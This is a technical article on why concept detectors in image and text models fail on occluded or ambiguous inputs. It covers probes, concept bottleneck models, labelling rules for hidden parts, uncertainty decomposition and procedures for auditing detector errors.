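# Failure patterns of concept detectors on ambiguous or partly hidden inputs, and how to locate them

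## What a concept detector is and where its errors come from

A concept detector is a rule that uses the activity inside a neural network to give a yes, a no or a score for a concept that people have a name for, such as "wheel" or "curved beak". Researchers use concept detectors to find out what a trained network represents. Engineers use them to check networks for driving or medical imaging, for example to see whether a network that finds pedestrians also represents heads and legs. Concept detectors' mistakes tend to cluster on inputs that people also find hard to judge, such as an object partly behind another.

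A photograph shows a car parked behind a hedge. The roof, windows and doors are visible, but the hedge covers the wheels. A dark curve low down between the leaves could be the edge of a tyre or a shadow. The photograph's label lists "wheel" as present. An engineer runs the photograph through an image classifier and applies a "wheel" detector to the classifier's internal activity. The detector outputs "no".

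According to the label, this is a false negative, because the concept is present under the labelling rule and the detector outputs no. A false positive is a yes when the concept is absent under the rule. Both definitions depend on the rule, so if it counted only wheels that a person can clearly see, the same output on the same photograph would be correct.

### Activations and the linear rule

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. By the last block of layers, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 locations with 2,048 numbers at each. Each of the 2,048 comes from a different unit (also called a channel or filter), which does the same calculation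 at every location. A location corresponds roughly to a patch of the photograph 32 pixels wide, though its numbers also depend on the surrounding pixels.

A detector's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached small linear classifiers, called probes, to many layers of a trained network without changing the network itself. On ResNet-50, they trained each probe to predict the same object categories as the network. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, a probe after the first block 94%, and a probe after the last block 31%. Yet no layer can add information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The bytes of the image file contain everything the picture does, but a person couldn't quickly find the lion in them. Deeper layers discard some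 information and put the rest into a form that a simple rule can use.

The simple rule is usually linear:

score = w·a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a fixed offset. The product w·a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The detector returns yes when the score is above a threshold, often zero.

A real detector has thousands of weights, but suppose one has only three. The first activation is high for dark round shapes, the second for foliage and the third for car bodywork, and training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a car on open tarmac with activations (1.2, 0.3, 0.8), the score is 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5, so the detector outputs yes. For the car behind the hedge, with activations (0.3, 0.9, 0.8), the score is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.9, so it outputs no.

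The score has dropped by 2.4. The fainter round shape accounts for 1.8 of that and the extra foliage for 0.6. Foliage has no inherent connection to wheels, but training would give it a negative weight if leaves appeared mostly in the examples without wheels. Moving the threshold only trades false negatives for false positives. Lowering it from 0 to −1 would make the detector report a wheel in this photograph, but the detector would then also accept every image without wheels that scores between −1 and 0, perhaps one of a boat in a garden.

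### Kinds of detector

The rule just worked through is a linear probe. When it is trained to separate images that show a concept, such as "striped", from random images that do not, its weights w are called a concept activation vector. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80 to 95% as the typical accuracy of such classifiers, so a fair number of errors is normal even without a hedge hiding part of the object. A probe for a whole image needs one list of activations per image. The 7 by 7 grid of ResNet-50 holds about 100,000 numbers, which Alain and Bengio reduced to 2,048 by pooling each unit over the grid. If the pooling is an average, a wheel that fills one location gets only 1/49 of the weight.

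An older and cruder detector is a single unit with a threshold. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set each unit's threshold so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all images and locations, exceeded it. They enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image and compared it with the pixels annotators had marked for each concept. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept when its IoU was above 0.04. One of their examples, from earlier work, is a unit that detects bicycle wheels.

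That threshold is so low that a unit can be labeled "wheel" and miss most wheels. If the unit's region and the marked region are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown reach only 30%, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

Fong and Vedaldi answered part of this problem in *Net2Vec* (2018) by combining units. Their detector applies one set of weights at every location of the grid. If a(i, j) is the list of activations at row i and column j, then

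score(i, j) = w·a(i, j)

and the scores together form a coarse heat map of where the concept is. To train the weights, one compares the map with regions that people have outlined. Net2Vec also has a whole-image version, with an offset b, that gives a single yes or no. A sparse variant, which *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses as a baseline, allows only 16 units a weight other than zero and so sits between the single unit and the full combination. For anyone studying errors, the map has an obvious attraction. On the hedge photograph it would show whether the score was low everywhere or had a faint peak at the dark curve.

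A weighted sum of activations may not capture some concepts. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) trained networks to sort drawings of trains into types, then detected concepts such as "passenger car" (a wagon with at least one circle inside) from the networks' activations. One of their detectors was a small nonlinear network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. Such a detector can count an activation for the concept when a second activation is low and against it when the second is high, which no linear rule can do. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) also allows nonlinear rules, using support vector classifiers with curved boundaries.

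All of these detectors are added to a network that was already trained for another purpose, whereas in a concept bottleneck model the detector is part of the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one layer to output named concepts and computed the final answer from those concepts alone. Their bird model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then uses them to pick one of 200 species. Its concept outputs were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for linear probes on a standard network. Koh and colleagues note in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the test images contain the same correlations.

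An image-text similarity score needs no labelled examples of the concept. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers. Training on captioned images brings the lists for matching pairs close together. The score for "wheel" is the cosine similarity between the image's list and the word's list, which is their dot product divided by the product of their magnitudes. This is the linear rule again, except that the text supplies the weights. The score has no natural threshold. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a bottleneck model built on CLIP scores, rescales each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the training set.

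CLIP scores seem to be poor evidence that a part is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) split images of one class by whether a given part was present and compared the average scores. The two averages were almost identical for both birds and monuments. The images without the part scored higher in 40 to 50% of cases, which is close to chance.

### Why researchers keep probes simple

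A powerful classifier can learn to recognize a concept by itself, so its success doesn't show that the network represents the concept. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a network that passes its input through unchanged. People can find wheels in the image, so a good enough classifier trained on the copied pixels could find them too, and we would wrongly conclude that the network represents wheels. Restricting the detector to a linear rule is meant to prevent this mistake.

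In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained the probes again to predict those. Because the tags were random, a probe could only predict them by memorising which word had which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Adding the hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise.

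Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as one. But the linear probe also memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on random tags, so a probe's simplicity is a matter of degree. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for more complex probes because a weak probe leads people to misjudge what the model has learned. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite likewise hold that linear combinations are in general not enough for concepts like theirs. Either kind of probe can mislead someone studying errors. When a linear probe misses a half-covered wheel, the activations may lack the information or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. A more powerful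 probe may find the wheel, but only because the probe itself learned to recognize it. It therefore helps to fit both on the same activations and compare them on the images where the linear one fails. If a small nonlinear detector finds such wheels in new photographs, the activations did contain the information.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry a property, but not that the network uses it, because researchers train the probe separately, after training the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, regards this as a main limitation of the method and describes experiments in which probes could detect a property that was of no use for the network's own task. So a probe's error about wheels need not make the network wrong about the car. In a bottleneck model, however, the error feeds directly into the final answer.

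### Four sources of an error

The detector's "no" on the hedge photograph could come from the label, the examples used to fit the detector, or the activations themselves. It could also come from a proxy, a feature that accompanies the concept in the training data and that the detector uses instead of the concept.

The first possible source of error is the label. If the dark curve is shadow, no wheel is visible, and whoever entered "wheel: present" relied on general knowledge about cars. Perhaps nobody labeled this photograph individually, since some datasets copy a class's typical concepts to every image of the class, as Koh and colleagues did with their bird images. The photograph may also not show enough for anyone to decide, because cars under repair sometimes stand on blocks, and the hedge would hide those too. In these cases, work on the detector is wasted because the fault is in the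 label.

Now suppose the curve is a tyre and the activations carry a usable trace of it. The detector can still miss the tyre if its training sample was too narrow, for example if it contained only cars on open tarmac with complete round wheels. The weights then suit complete wheels, and they may include accidental ones such as the −1 on foliage. Nicolson and colleagues showed with synthetic images that when all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, a detector could respond to stripes on the left of the image rather than stripes in general. Fong and Vedaldi traced some of Net2Vec's failures to concepts with few training examples.

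They traced others to very small objects, which suggests that the network is the source. A tyre edge five pixels wide takes up little of a 32-pixel patch, and the network may have lost it by the last block. If so, refitting the detector on that layer won't recover it, though an earlier layer may still hold it. A network can also lose a concept that is clear in the image. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could not extract "has an open-roof car" from any of three train-sorting networks, none of which needed the concept for its task. They had 800 training examples for each detector, which was enough to get good results for other concepts, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. A stronger detector might conceivably have found something.

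A detector could instead rely on a proxy for wheels, such as the road under them or a headlight nearby, since wheels in photographs mostly appear with both. The Net2Vec weight vectors closest to the one for "wheel" include those for headlight, car, road and licence plate. This is suggestive at most, because things that occur together may have similar vectors even when the detector does need a wheel. But if the detector relies on the strip of road below the car, the hedge hides both the strip and the wheels, and the score falls because the strip is hidden.

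Two studies give firmer evidence of proxies. One of the three train networks did not need the concept "long train", yet a detector could read it from the activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to the dataset, where most trains of the type in question were long. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), covering the head of a bird in a photograph lowered a bottleneck model's concept scores by 0.755 on average, while covering other parts lowered them by only 0.135. The model often relied on the head, whatever part the concept named.

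Detectors often learn a proxy because their training sample was narrow, so these two sources of error overlap. Schwalbe and colleagues tested Net2Vec-style detectors for more than 50 concepts in seven networks and found that the detectors often depended on the background. To separate the causes, they suggest refitting the detector on the same objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Errors that this reduces came from the detector's original training examples, while errors that remain suggest a bias in the network's own activations. False positives also help distinguish a proxy from a narrow sample. A detector merely trained on too few kinds of wheel will miss unfamiliar ones, while a detector that responds to road will also report wheels on an empty street.

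### From one error to a pattern

Each of these sources can produce the same score of −0.9 and the same "no" on the hedge photograph. Examining the photograph or the score therefore does little to show which source caused the error, but the sources affect the detector's results on other photographs differently.

| Source of the error | Where else errors should turn up | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
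| Wrong or undecidable label | Images on which careful people disagree with the label or with each other | A new look at the labels, with the detector left alone |
| Narrow sample | Views that the fitting examples lacked, including large wheels behind a thin fence | Refitting on examples of those views |
| Information missing from the activations | Wheels below a certain size, whatever stands in front of them | Reading another layer or network; refitting on the same layer should fail |
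| Proxy | Wheels without the proxy, such as a stack of them in a workshop, and false positives where the proxy appears alone | Covering or removing the proxy while the wheel stays in view |

These expectations are about many images, and a set of real photographs seldom separates them clearly. Cars behind hedges, for example, may stand farther from the camera than cars in a car park, so their wheels are smaller as well as partly covered. A high error rate on "cars behind hedges" is then equally consistent with a narrow training sample and with missing information. Distinguishing the two requires hedge photographs in which the visible piece of tyre is large, and open views in which the whole wheel is tiny. If the detector fails on the large, partly covered tyres and succeeds on the tiny open wheels, size is not the cause, and the detector's training examples are the next thing to check.

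## Deciding the right answer when the evidence is hidden or ambiguous

A photograph shows a male cardinal from behind, so its belly is hidden. The label lists "has a red belly" as present, but a concept detector outputs "no". Whether the detector is wrong depends on whether the label means that the bird has a red belly or that the photograph shows one.

Under the visible-presence rule, a concept is present only if the image shows it. Under the inferred-presence rule, it is present if the object has it, even when the image doesn't show it. The rules can give different answers only when the relevant part of the object, such as an animal's belly, is out of view.

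| The bird in the photograph | Detector's output | Visible-presence rule | Inferred-presence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly, in view | yes | correct | correct |
| Red belly, in view | no | false negative | false negative |
| Red belly, out of view | yes | false positive | correct |
| Red belly, out of view | no | correct | false negative |
| Brown belly, out of view | yes | false positive | false positive |

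The choice of labeling rule can reverse which of two detectors looks better. For example, a test set might contain 100 photographs of red-bellied birds, 70 of which show the belly. Detector A outputs yes only when a red belly is visible. Detector B recognizes the species from the head, so it outputs yes for all 100. Under the visible-presence rule, A makes no errors and B makes 30 false positives. Under the inferred-presence rule, A makes 30 false negatives and B makes no errors, even though B doesn't respond to bellies at all.

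The visible-presence rule therefore suits most work on what a detector has learned, and any use in which a person will compare the output with the image. A radiologist who reads "bone spur" next to an x-ray expects to see the spur in the image. The inferred-presence rule suits decisions about the object itself. A driving system should treat a pedestrian behind a parked van as having legs, and someone cataloguing birds wants the colour of the belly even when the photo doesn't show it.

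Both rules leave some images undecided. Under the visible-presence rule, someone must still decide whether a sliver of red between two leaves counts. The inferred-presence rule often requires evidence from outside the image, such as a second photograph of the same bird. Without it, the right answer is sometimes unknown.

### How one bird dataset came to use both rules

The standard test set for concept bottleneck models is a collection of bird photographs known as CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the collection was built from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. A single crowdworker supplied each attribute label and marked how certain the answer was, choosing from "not visible", "guessing", "probably"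 and "definitely".

According to its README file, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* records an attribute's presence and the annotator's certainty in separate columns. Presence can only be 0 or 1, even when the body part is out of view, so anyone who loads that column alone can't tell whether a 0 for "red belly" means that the belly was hidden or that it was plainly brown. The dataset has better information on part locations. About five workers per photograph marked the location of 15 body parts or said that a part was not visible, and the files keep each worker's answer. Most photographs therefore have several judgments of whether the belly is visible, but only one of whether it is red.

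Koh and colleagues considered these single answers too noisy to train on. The workers were not bird experts, and some chose "red" for a belly that others called "rufous", a reddish brown. So they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". They dropped the attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which cut the list from 312 to 112. The vote replaced instance-level labels, which record what someone saw in one photograph, with class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species.

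The vote removes real differences along with the noise. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions where something hides a part and where birds of one species differ by sex or age. For example, female cardinals are mostly brown, but if the vote for cardinals is "red belly", a female gets that label even in a photograph that shows her belly clearly. Class-level labels therefore only approximate the inferred-presence rule, because they describe a typical member of the species rather than the bird in the photograph. The vote also removes information about how often people agreed. CUB's files give the percentage of times people saw each attribute in each species, but the vote turns both 51% and 99% into a yes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the class-level labels matched the per-image answers on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs.

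In a bottleneck model, a person can correct a concept by hand and let the model recompute its final answer. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections in the same paper, they applied the other rule and set every concept that the photograph did not show to 0, whatever the species label was. For the cardinal seen from behind, "red belly" would be 1 during training and 0 during correction. Each choice makes sense on its own, since a person looking at that photograph couldn't tell what color the belly is. But the correction then replaces an output that matches the training label, so it would be wrong to count it as fixing an error.

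In their second dataset, of knee x-rays, radiologists labeled each patient individually. Two radiologists graded the narrowing of the joint space, with a procedure for settling some disagreements. Only one radiologist recorded each of the other findings, so for most findings there is no way to know whether a second expert would have agreed.

### How people answer when they can give degrees

A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how sure the person was. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to label CUB photographs with probabilities. Each person labelled two photographs. For each of the 28 attribute groups, they picked the options that seemed plausible and rated each option on a slider from 0 to 100. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 of these graded answers.

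The bars show how probable a person thinks each option is and which options they are choosing between, neither of which CUB's certainty marks specify. "Probably" has no fixed number, and when Collins and colleagues used the marks to correct a trained model's concepts, the number they assumed for it sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The marks also don't show when someone labelling a beak has ruled out "rounded" and is hesitating only between "dagger-like" and "pointed", at perhaps 70% and 30%. Collins and colleagues call this narrow uncertainty, and they call doubt spread over all the options broad uncertainty.

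When people used the bars to assign probabilities, their totals across the options stayed close to 100 for eye colour but varied widely for upperparts colour, partly because a bird's back can have several colours at once. They also gave substantial probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had filtered out. The most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started. On average, people set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, perhaps because rounding takes less effort.

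Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities with the original CUB answers averaged over each species, and they warn that this average is not definitive truth. It is an awkward standard for hidden parts, because someone who can't see the tail and spreads the probability evenly over the tail shapes has described the photograph honestly, but scores badly if nearly every bird of that species has a forked tail. Collins and colleagues also note that even an expert may be unable to answer when a part is hidden.

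CUB's certainty marks are worth keeping, even though they are crude. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave language models the attributes that workers had recorded as present in a photograph and asked them to choose the species from seven to nine candidates. They then added the certainty marks to the same list. All three text-only models improved in every set-up, by up to 7.84 points of macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each species equal weight. Models that could also see the photograph gained at most 2.07 points, as one would expect if the marks partly substitute for seeing it.

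Recording doubt as "no" can make hand corrections to a model less helpful. CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, has a separate label for uncertain findings. Collins and colleagues found that hand corrections helped a model less when they entered those findings as 0 than when they entered a higher value. At 0, the model could not distinguish an uncertain finding from a negative one.

### Apparent mistakes that were not mistakes

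Labels can be wrong or incomplete even when nothing in the image is hidden. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined how much this matters on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They used about 20,000 images for which earlier reviewers had allowed more than one correct answer, and a large classifier still made 676 apparent mistakes.

A panel of five reviewed all the images themselves because earlier studies had found such cases too hard for non-experts. For 221 of the images, the classifier had given an answer that nobody had assessed before. Each panelist judged all 221, and the panel discussed every image on which it was not unanimous. Sometimes a single panelist had noticed something that changed the verdict. After discussion, the panel recorded the majority view, or "unclear" for a tie. It found that in 140 of the 221 cases the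 classifier was right or the label was wrong.

After a second pass over the remaining images, 378 of the original 676 apparent mistakes were left. The other 298, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear answers or images with faulty labels. The classifier's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel rated about 41% of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understands the categories would find them obviously wrong. There were still plenty of real errors to study, but anyone who had looked for patterns in all 676 would have mixed them with the 298 other cases.

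Two of the panel's verdicts show how hard it is to state a rule in advance. In one image, the classifier answered "taxi" for a car when only its yellow colour suggested it was one. The panel recognized a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in and searched for pictures of that city's taxis. Those taxis were the same model and had the same licence plate design, so the panel accepted the answer. Another image showed a desk, a monitor and a mouse, and the classifier answered "desktop computer". A computer was probably nearby but not in the picture, so the panel counted the answer as a mistake. The panel apparently required the object to be in view but accepted evidence from anywhere about what kind of object it was. That rule is reasonable, but few people would infer it from the word "visible" alone.

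However, the review could hardly do anything but raise the classifier's measured accuracy, because the panel examined only apparent mistakes and never saw the cases in which the classifier agreed with a wrong label. The panelists also saw the classifier's answer and score while judging, which may have made them more willing to accept that answer.

### Doubt in the image and doubt in the model

Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.6 for "red belly". The photograph may show a reddish blur that experts would argue about, or a belly that anyone would call red, but in an evening light that the training photographs lacked. More training photographs would help with the evening light but not with the blur. Aleatoric uncertainty (more plainly, "image doubt") comes from the input, while epistemic uncertainty ("model doubt") comes from the model's limited training.

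One probability can't separate the two, but several detectors for the same concept can go some way towards it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a standard calculation based on entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a probability p, measured in bits, is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The total doubt is the entropy of the detectors' average probability. The image doubt is the average of their separate entropies, and the model doubt is the total minus the image doubt. If two detectors both give 0.5, the total is 1 and all of it is image doubt. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1, but each detector's entropy is only 0.08, so 0.92 of the total is model doubt.

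The name "image doubt" is a slight overstatement, because the calculation uses the detectors' own probabilities, which depend on the training labels. If none of those labels recorded uncertainty about a hidden belly, the detectors' probabilities may not reflect it either.

ProbCBM was an early attempt to build uncertainty into a bottleneck model. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) observes that photographs often don't show clearly whether a concept is present, but an ordinary bottleneck model ignores this ambiguity when it predicts each concept. ProbCBM represents each concept in an image by a normal distribution over vectors, and a wide distribution indicates an uncertain concept. It also derives the uncertainty about the final class from the uncertainty about the concepts, so a user can trace uncertainty about a bird's species back to, for example,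 uncertainty about its beak. However, the user can't tell from the width whether to collect more training photographs or to accept that the beak is unclear.

### The credal method, step by step

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, estimate the two kinds of doubt with separate parts of a model. They tested the method only on text. Their main dataset, CEBaB, contains restaurant reviews, with concepts for the quality of the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise level. Annotators could answer "unknown" when a review did not settle the matter, and did so for 52% of the labels. A review that never mentions noise is comparable to a photograph in which the belly is out of view.

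The model handles a review as follows:

1. A language model turns the review into a list of activations. Its original weights stay fixed.
2. Five small predictors, called concept heads, each compute a probability for every concept. They differ in size and in training settings, so that they don't all make the same mistakes.
3. For each concept, the model keeps the lowest and the highest of the five probabilities. The range between them is a credal set, a set of probabilities that replaces a single estimate.
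4. The variance of the five probabilities measures the model doubt.
5. A separate output estimates the doubt in the text. It learns from how much the annotators disagreed about each concept in the training reviews, and it needs no annotators afterwards.
6. A linear classifier computes the final rating from the average probabilities.

Suppose the heads give "good service" probabilities of 0.62, 0.70, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.68. The variance is 0.0016, so the heads nearly agree. If they instead give 0.10, 0.95, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.60, the variance is 0.095, so they disagree widely. A user who saw only the averages, 0.68 and 0.58, would hardly notice a difference.

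The ranges can also pass through the linear classifier, to show how far a final score could move. The lowest possible score for a rating is

lowest score = Σ(positive weights) w·low + Σ(negative weights) w·high + b

where low and high are the ends of each concept's range, w is its weight and b is the rating's offset. Swapping low and high gives the highest possible score. If the top rating's lowest score is still above every other rating's highest score, the disagreement between the heads makes no difference to the result.

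On CEBaB, the separate output closely matched human doubt, with a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of "unknown" answers, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. The correlation was highest for noise (0.83), where about three quarters of the labels were "unknown", and lowest for food (0.72), where a quarter were. The variance between heads correlated with errors in the final rating at 0.287, compared with 0.189 for an ordinary ensemble.

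Changing parts of the model showed that the two measures are separate. Without the special output, the correlation with "unknown" answers fell to 0.356, while the correlation between model uncertainty and errors stayed at 0.285. Increasing the number of heads from 3 to 15 raised the correlation with errors from 0.189 to 0.312 and left the correlation with "unknown" answers at about 0.78.

The comparison with competing methods favors the new model, because only it learned from annotators' disagreement. The best version trained without disagreement labels reached 0.523, still better than the competitors. On other data, the correlation with disagreement was much weaker, at most 0.198 for emotions in online comments and 0.463 for hateful posts. The correlation of 0.287 with errors is modest, as Mukherjee and colleagues say, so many errors must occur while the heads agree.

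They also divided the reviews into four groups, splitting at the median of each kind of doubt. When the heads disagreed about a clear text, the final rating was right 56.6% of the time, and they recommend collecting more training data for such cases. When the heads agreed about an unclear text, it was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.8% for reviews with little doubt of either kind. A high value from the separate output therefore does not indicate that the final rating is wrong. For example, the one-word review "Disappointing." is easy to rate as negative, although nobody could tell from it whether the food or the service was to blame.

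### Can a detector's own uncertainty flag a hidden part?

If a model's uncertainty reliably rose when a part was hidden, one could use it to find hidden parts without human labels. Models seem to differ in how reliably their uncertainty rises, and the evidence is thin.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a new training method and compares it with ProbCBM on randomly chosen test images. When a concept looks ambiguous, the new method tends to give higher uncertainty, while ProbCBM often gives low uncertainty. The comparison covers only a few images and comes from the paper proposing one of the methods, so it can't establish how common either result is. The new method calculates uncertainty as c(1 − c), where c is the probability of the concept. This peaks at 0.25 when c = 0.5 and falls to about 0.02 when c = 0.98, so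 it can't flag a detector that gives a probability of 0.98 for a belly that isn't visible in the image.

Class-level labels encourage exactly such outputs. Training usually minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy. Suppose that among photographs the network can't tell apart, a fraction q carry the label "red belly". The expected loss for an output p is then

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p = q. If the vote gives cardinals a red belly, every photograph of a cardinal has that label, including the ones taken from behind. For a network that recognizes the species, q is 1, and the best output is as close to 1 as possible. The detector is confidently wrong under the visible-presence rule because it has learned its labels well.

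Instance-level labels would change this, but they would not always make the detector less confident about hidden parts. If annotators marked "red belly" in 30% of the back views, the best output for a back view would be 0.3, which looks suitably uncertain. If they marked every unseen belly as "no", the best output would be near 0, which is correct under the visible-presence rule but just as confident as before. Low confidence reflects disagreement among the training labels, so a hidden part produces it only if the labels for hidden parts disagree.

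Adding more detectors won't help much if they all learn from the same labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five bottleneck models on CUB with different random starting points, and their detectors agreed on 95.7% of the yes-or-no concept outputs. When a bird's belly is hidden, the detectors may agree only because all five rely on the same species cues. A more flexible design may not fix this either. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) finds that using newer bottleneck models, including ProbCBM, can reduce the influence of irrelevant image regions in some situations but does not eliminate it. A belly score that depends on the head need not change when a branch covers the belly.

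An uncertainty measure is easy to test for a given detector. The test uses photographs of one red-bellied species and compares the detector's uncertainty when CUB's workers could see the belly with its uncertainty when they could not. If the two sets of values largely overlap, the measure is no use for finding hidden bellies. The test requires visibility labels for only a sample of photographs.

### A labelling procedure

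Whoever checks a detector's errors should first write down the rule for deciding the right answer, with borderline examples such as the taxi and the desktop computer. For wheels, the rule might be that the answer is yes if some tyre or rim is in view and a person could recognize it with the rest of the car covered.

For each image, annotators then record how much of the part they can see (all, some or none) and, in a separate column, whether the concept is present (yes, no or cannot tell). Keeping the columns separate makes it possible to count errors under the visible-presence rule now and, with some outside evidence about the objects, under the inferred-presence rule later. It is better if the annotators don't see the detector's output. Anyone who later combines the answers into class-level labels should leave out the images in which the part was hidden. Otherwise, a majority vote could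 mark a tail as absent because most photographs cut it off.

Several annotators per image are expensive, and graded answers take people longer still, so a subsample of a few hundred images has to do. It should include images on which the detector and the label agree, to avoid the tilt in the ImageNet review. Raw agreement between two annotators can look better than it is, especially for rare concepts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

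κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each answer yes for a fifth of the images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which is low. Low agreement may mean that the images or the instructions are unclear, and a discussion like the ImageNet panel's helps to find out which. Images that people still disagree on after the discussion count as undecidable.

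The error rate should then be reported both with and without the undecidable images. Suppose a wheel detector disagrees with the original labels on 150 of 1,000 photographs. The annotators find 100 photographs undecidable, including 60 of those 150, and confirm the original labels of the other 900.

| How the undecidable photographs count | Errors | Photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their original labels | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
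| Not at all | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| All as correct | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |
| All as errors | 190 | 1,000 | 19% |

The 10% figure is the one to use when looking for causes. The gap between 9% and 19% indicates how much the result depends on photographs whose right answer nobody can determine.

Any group of images that seems to cause trouble needs the same calculation. Suppose 130 of the photographs show cars behind hedges, and the detector disagrees with the label on 70, or 54%. If 60 of the hedge photographs are undecidable, including 50 of the 70 apparent errors, removing them leaves 20 errors among 70 photographs, or 29%. This is still nearly three times the overall rate of 10%, so hedges seem to cause the detector some difficulty, and those 20 photographs are the ones to investigate.

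## Measuring errors against suspected causes

The wheel detector's high error rate on hedge photographs makes hedges a suspect, but the distance or angle of the cars could also be to blame. When someone can name the possible causes in advance, the way to compare them is to record each one for every image and count the errors in each group. (Automatic grouping, for causes that nobody has thought of, is the subject of the next section.)

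### What to record for each image

Five properties are worth recording for a part such as a wheel: occlusion (something stands in front of it), truncation (the image frame cuts it off), size, pose and background. All but the background should be measured for the wheel rather than the whole car, because a hedge that hides a tenth of the car can hide most of a wheel.

Occlusion comes in degrees. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a test set for models that control robots, defines its severity as

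severity = (full area − visible area) / full area

If a wheel would cover 2,000 pixels when fully visible and 500 of them are in view, the severity is 0.75. In an ordinary photograph the full area is an estimate, so three or four coarse levels of severity are enough.

Size should mean the estimated diameter of the whole wheel. If it meant the number of visible pixels, covering part of a wheel would also make it "small", and nobody could separate errors caused by size from errors caused by covering.

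A vision model can fill in these columns, but it makes sense to check its occlusion column against a few hundred human answers before trusting it. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested people and 22 models that accept both images and text, using photographs with generated objects pasted in so that the hidden share of each target was known exactly. Asked whether an object was partly covered, people were right 96.7% of the time and the best model 76.9%. Many of the models tended to answer "no". Asked to pick the hidden share from four ranges, each 5 percentage points wide, people were right 79% of the time and the models 27% on average, where guessing gives 25%. These were the models of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

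### Counting misses and false alarms separately

The false negative rate uses only images where the concept is present, and the false positive rate only images where it is absent. Under the visible-presence rule, an image of a car with one wheel half covered is used for the false negative rate, and one with every wheel out of view is used for the false positive rate. Putting both in a single "occluded" group would mix missed wheels with falsely detected ones.

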